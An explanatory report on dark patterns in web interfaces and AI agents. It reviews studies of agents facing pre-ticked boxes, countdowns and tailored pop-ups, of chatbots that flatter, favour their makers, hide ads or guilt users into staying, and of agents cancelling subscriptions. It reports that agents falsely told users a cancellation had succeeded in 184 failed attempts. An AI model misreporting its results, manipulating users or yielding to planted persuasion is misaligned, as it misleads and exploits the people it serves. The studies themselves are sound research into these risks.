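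Seven familiar design principles had mixed results with agents. Error messages that included a fix helped agents recover. Splitting a form into several pages added steps without a clear benefit, and explaining why a button was greyed out made no consistent difference. Extra confirmation screens only made tasks longer.

Gao measured whether agents finished the task and how many steps they took, and notes that this does not measure the safety value of confirmation. The results therefore don't justify dropping confirmation screens for agents. If an agent is already doing the right thing, a confirmation screen can only slow it down. A test of the screen's safety value would have to include runs in which the agent has picked the wrong hotel, and count how often the screen leads the agent or its user to notice.

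Extra confirmations can also obstruct agents. When Wang and colleagues put two before the minimum-permission option, completion fell by 4 percentage points for GPT-6 Luna and by 24 for an older model. A clearer page also doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on the information. Affora's rules would make a pre-ticked box easy to detect, but Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 had already detected one and left it ticked.

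### When the conversation does the steering

Mathur and colleagues could survey 11,000 online shops because most visitors to a web page see roughly the same thing. A researcher can save the page, count the pre-ticked boxes and check it again later. The EU court also had a single label to judge when it considered Booking.com's "complete booking" button.

In a chat, the model writes each reply for one person, perhaps drawing on what it has stored about her, and someone else who asks the same question may get different wording. A regulator investigating an assistant therefore has no shared page to inspect. It would have to collect many conversations or send many test questions, then decide what counts as manipulation in ordinary prose. The user does have a transcript, which a visit to a website rarely leaves, but it doesn't show what the assistant told other people.

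Omissions are also harder to notice in a conversation. On the travel site, "cancel anyway" may be small and grey, but it is on the page. If the traveller asks an assistant for a hotel in Lisbon and it suggests three, nothing shows her that it left out a cheaper one. The assistant can also try a different argument if she rejects a suggestion, whereas a printed slogan stays the same.

WebDecept offers limited evidence that tailored wording can make a pop-up more effective. Shi and colleagues compared a fixed pop-up with one that a language model had written to suit the shopper's goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked the fixed pop-up in 62 per cent of cases and the tailored one in 100 per cent, while GPT-4o's rate rose from 53 to 83 per cent. GPT-5.1 ignored almost all pop-ups of both kinds. The study tested agents, so it doesn't tell us how people would respond.

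DarkBench (Kran et al., 2025) uses 660 prompts to test language models for manipulative replies. Its six categories include favouring the developer's own products, trying to keep the user talking, flattery, and changing a text's meaning while supposedly only rewording it. Across 14 models, 48 per cent of replies contained at least one dark pattern. Changed meanings were the most common, at 79 per cent of the relevant replies, and flattery was the least common, at 13 per cent. *Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* (2026), a proposal for governing how people and agents interact, calls DarkBench the strongest evidence so far on current designs.

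The researchers wrote the prompts to bring out manipulative behaviour, so these figures don't mean that half of ordinary conversations are manipulative. Other language models judged the replies, and the models in the study are now old. One category, harmful content, isn't really steering. Cuvin and colleagues count a design as a dark pattern only if someone meant it to deceive or manipulate, but a model can learn to flatter without anyone intending it, because people gave flattering replies higher ratings. The effect on the user may be the same, though it is harder to say who is responsible.

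In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found clearer cases of dark patterns in companion apps, where people chat with an AI character for company. They examined 1,200 real goodbyes in six popular apps. In five of the apps, roughly 40 per cent of replies to these goodbyes used emotional pressure to delay the user's departure, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The sixth app never did this, so the behaviour is avoidable.

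In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies to a goodbye increased people's activity afterward, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect. Some of the tactics also made people more likely to say they would leave the app. A company that judged its replies only by how long people stayed could easily miss that risk.

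Advertising gives makers of assistants a financial reason to steer users. In a 2024 experiment, Brian Tang and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot that could work personalised product advertisements into its answers. People struggled to detect the advertisements and preferred answers in which they were hidden. The chatbot had a disclosure that users could click on, but people tried to change their advertising settings by typing a request instead. Someone used to doing everything through conversation may never open the settings page meant to protect them. The researchers built the chatbot themselves, so the experiment shows that hidden advertising can work but doesn't measure how often commercial assistants use it.

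Sellers can also try to influence the agent. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues had agents shop in a simulated store. The agents tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to favour those the store endorsed. A seller could win a larger share of sales by making small changes to a product's description to suit the agents. A shopper who sees only the agent's recommendation would not know that the wording had influenced it.

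People may not object to dark patterns even when they could notice them. *Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* cites interviews with 34 users of AI systems who had come to see dark patterns as normal and described them as helpful.

### Can an agent protect its user?

An agent could also be the best defence people have had against dark patterns. It can read ten pages of terms in seconds and untick every box on every page without getting tired, and it needn't rush because of a countdown clock. The traveller could write "cancel my subscription, and don't accept any offers" and never see the five pages the company put in her way.

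*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) is the best test of this idea. In it, 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) made bookings on simulated websites. The user's standing instructions were to choose the cheapest option that met her needs, buy no extras she hadn't requested and share only what the service required. Each website had a plain version and others that each added one pressure.

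| Added pressure | Failure that Liu counted | Plain version | With the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top position and a "sponsored" label | Booked a dearer option | 11% | 12% |
| Scarcity notice and countdown | Booked a dearer option | 11% | 14% |
| Pre-ticked extra | Bought an extra the user didn't want | 0% | 11.3% |
| Two "recommended" form fields | Shared a detail the service didn't need | 2.4% | 58% |

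The agents usually ignored labels and countdowns but often filled in optional fields. Liu suggests that the instruction to pick the cheapest suitable option may explain why labels and urgency had little effect, but did not test the agents without that instruction. The air fryer task fits this explanation, since "best" gives an agent no rule for choosing and the pop-up could supply a reason.

Liu tested whether telling agents in advance to refuse offers changed how they handled cancellations. The websites tried to keep customers with discounts, offers to pause the subscription and wording that made them feel guilty. Agents given the instruction accepted no offers in 1,343 attempts. When the request to cancel was the same but lacked this instruction, they accepted an offer or a pause in 168 of 1,343 attempts, almost all of them by three models. The test suggests that adding "and refuse any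 offers" is worth the few seconds it takes.

These cancellations also showed that an agent can leave its user worse off than the website alone would. The agent failed to cancel in 440 of the attempts on obstructive websites, and in 184 of those it told the user that it had succeeded. A person who gives up partway through cancelling on the website at least knows that she is still a subscriber. To keep the user from being misled, the harness could look up the subscription's status in the company's records after the attempt and show it to the user.

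Liu's websites were plain text and showed six options with their prices, which makes comparison easier than on most real sites. Liu didn't test people, so we can't tell from the study whether the agents did better than their users would have. In the DECEPTICON tests, which included people, the agents did much worse than the people. Cuvin and colleagues also found that dark patterns worked more often on larger models, while Liu found that larger models generally served the user better. This difference may again come from the user's instructions, which were far more detailed in Liu's tests.

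There is less evidence that agents use their ability to read terms. GPT-5.6 Luna accepted unnecessary terms in all six cases on TrickyArena's health site. In one DECEPTICON run, an agent explicitly warned about dark patterns wrote of the terms and conditions, "nobody reads these, but I'll humor them", then pressed a button that let it accept them without reading them.

Refusing on the user's behalf has limits too. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agents generally have no built-in way to pass on a person's privacy choices, so each refusal depends on the agent finding and using the right control. Even then, the company may ignore the refusal. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) cites a study of 97,000 websites in the EU, which found that 65.4 per cent of those with a "reject" option still set advertising or analytics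 cookies after a visitor had used it. An agent that clicks "reject" would save its user some tedious work, but a browser that blocks those cookies would protect her even if the website ignored her choice.
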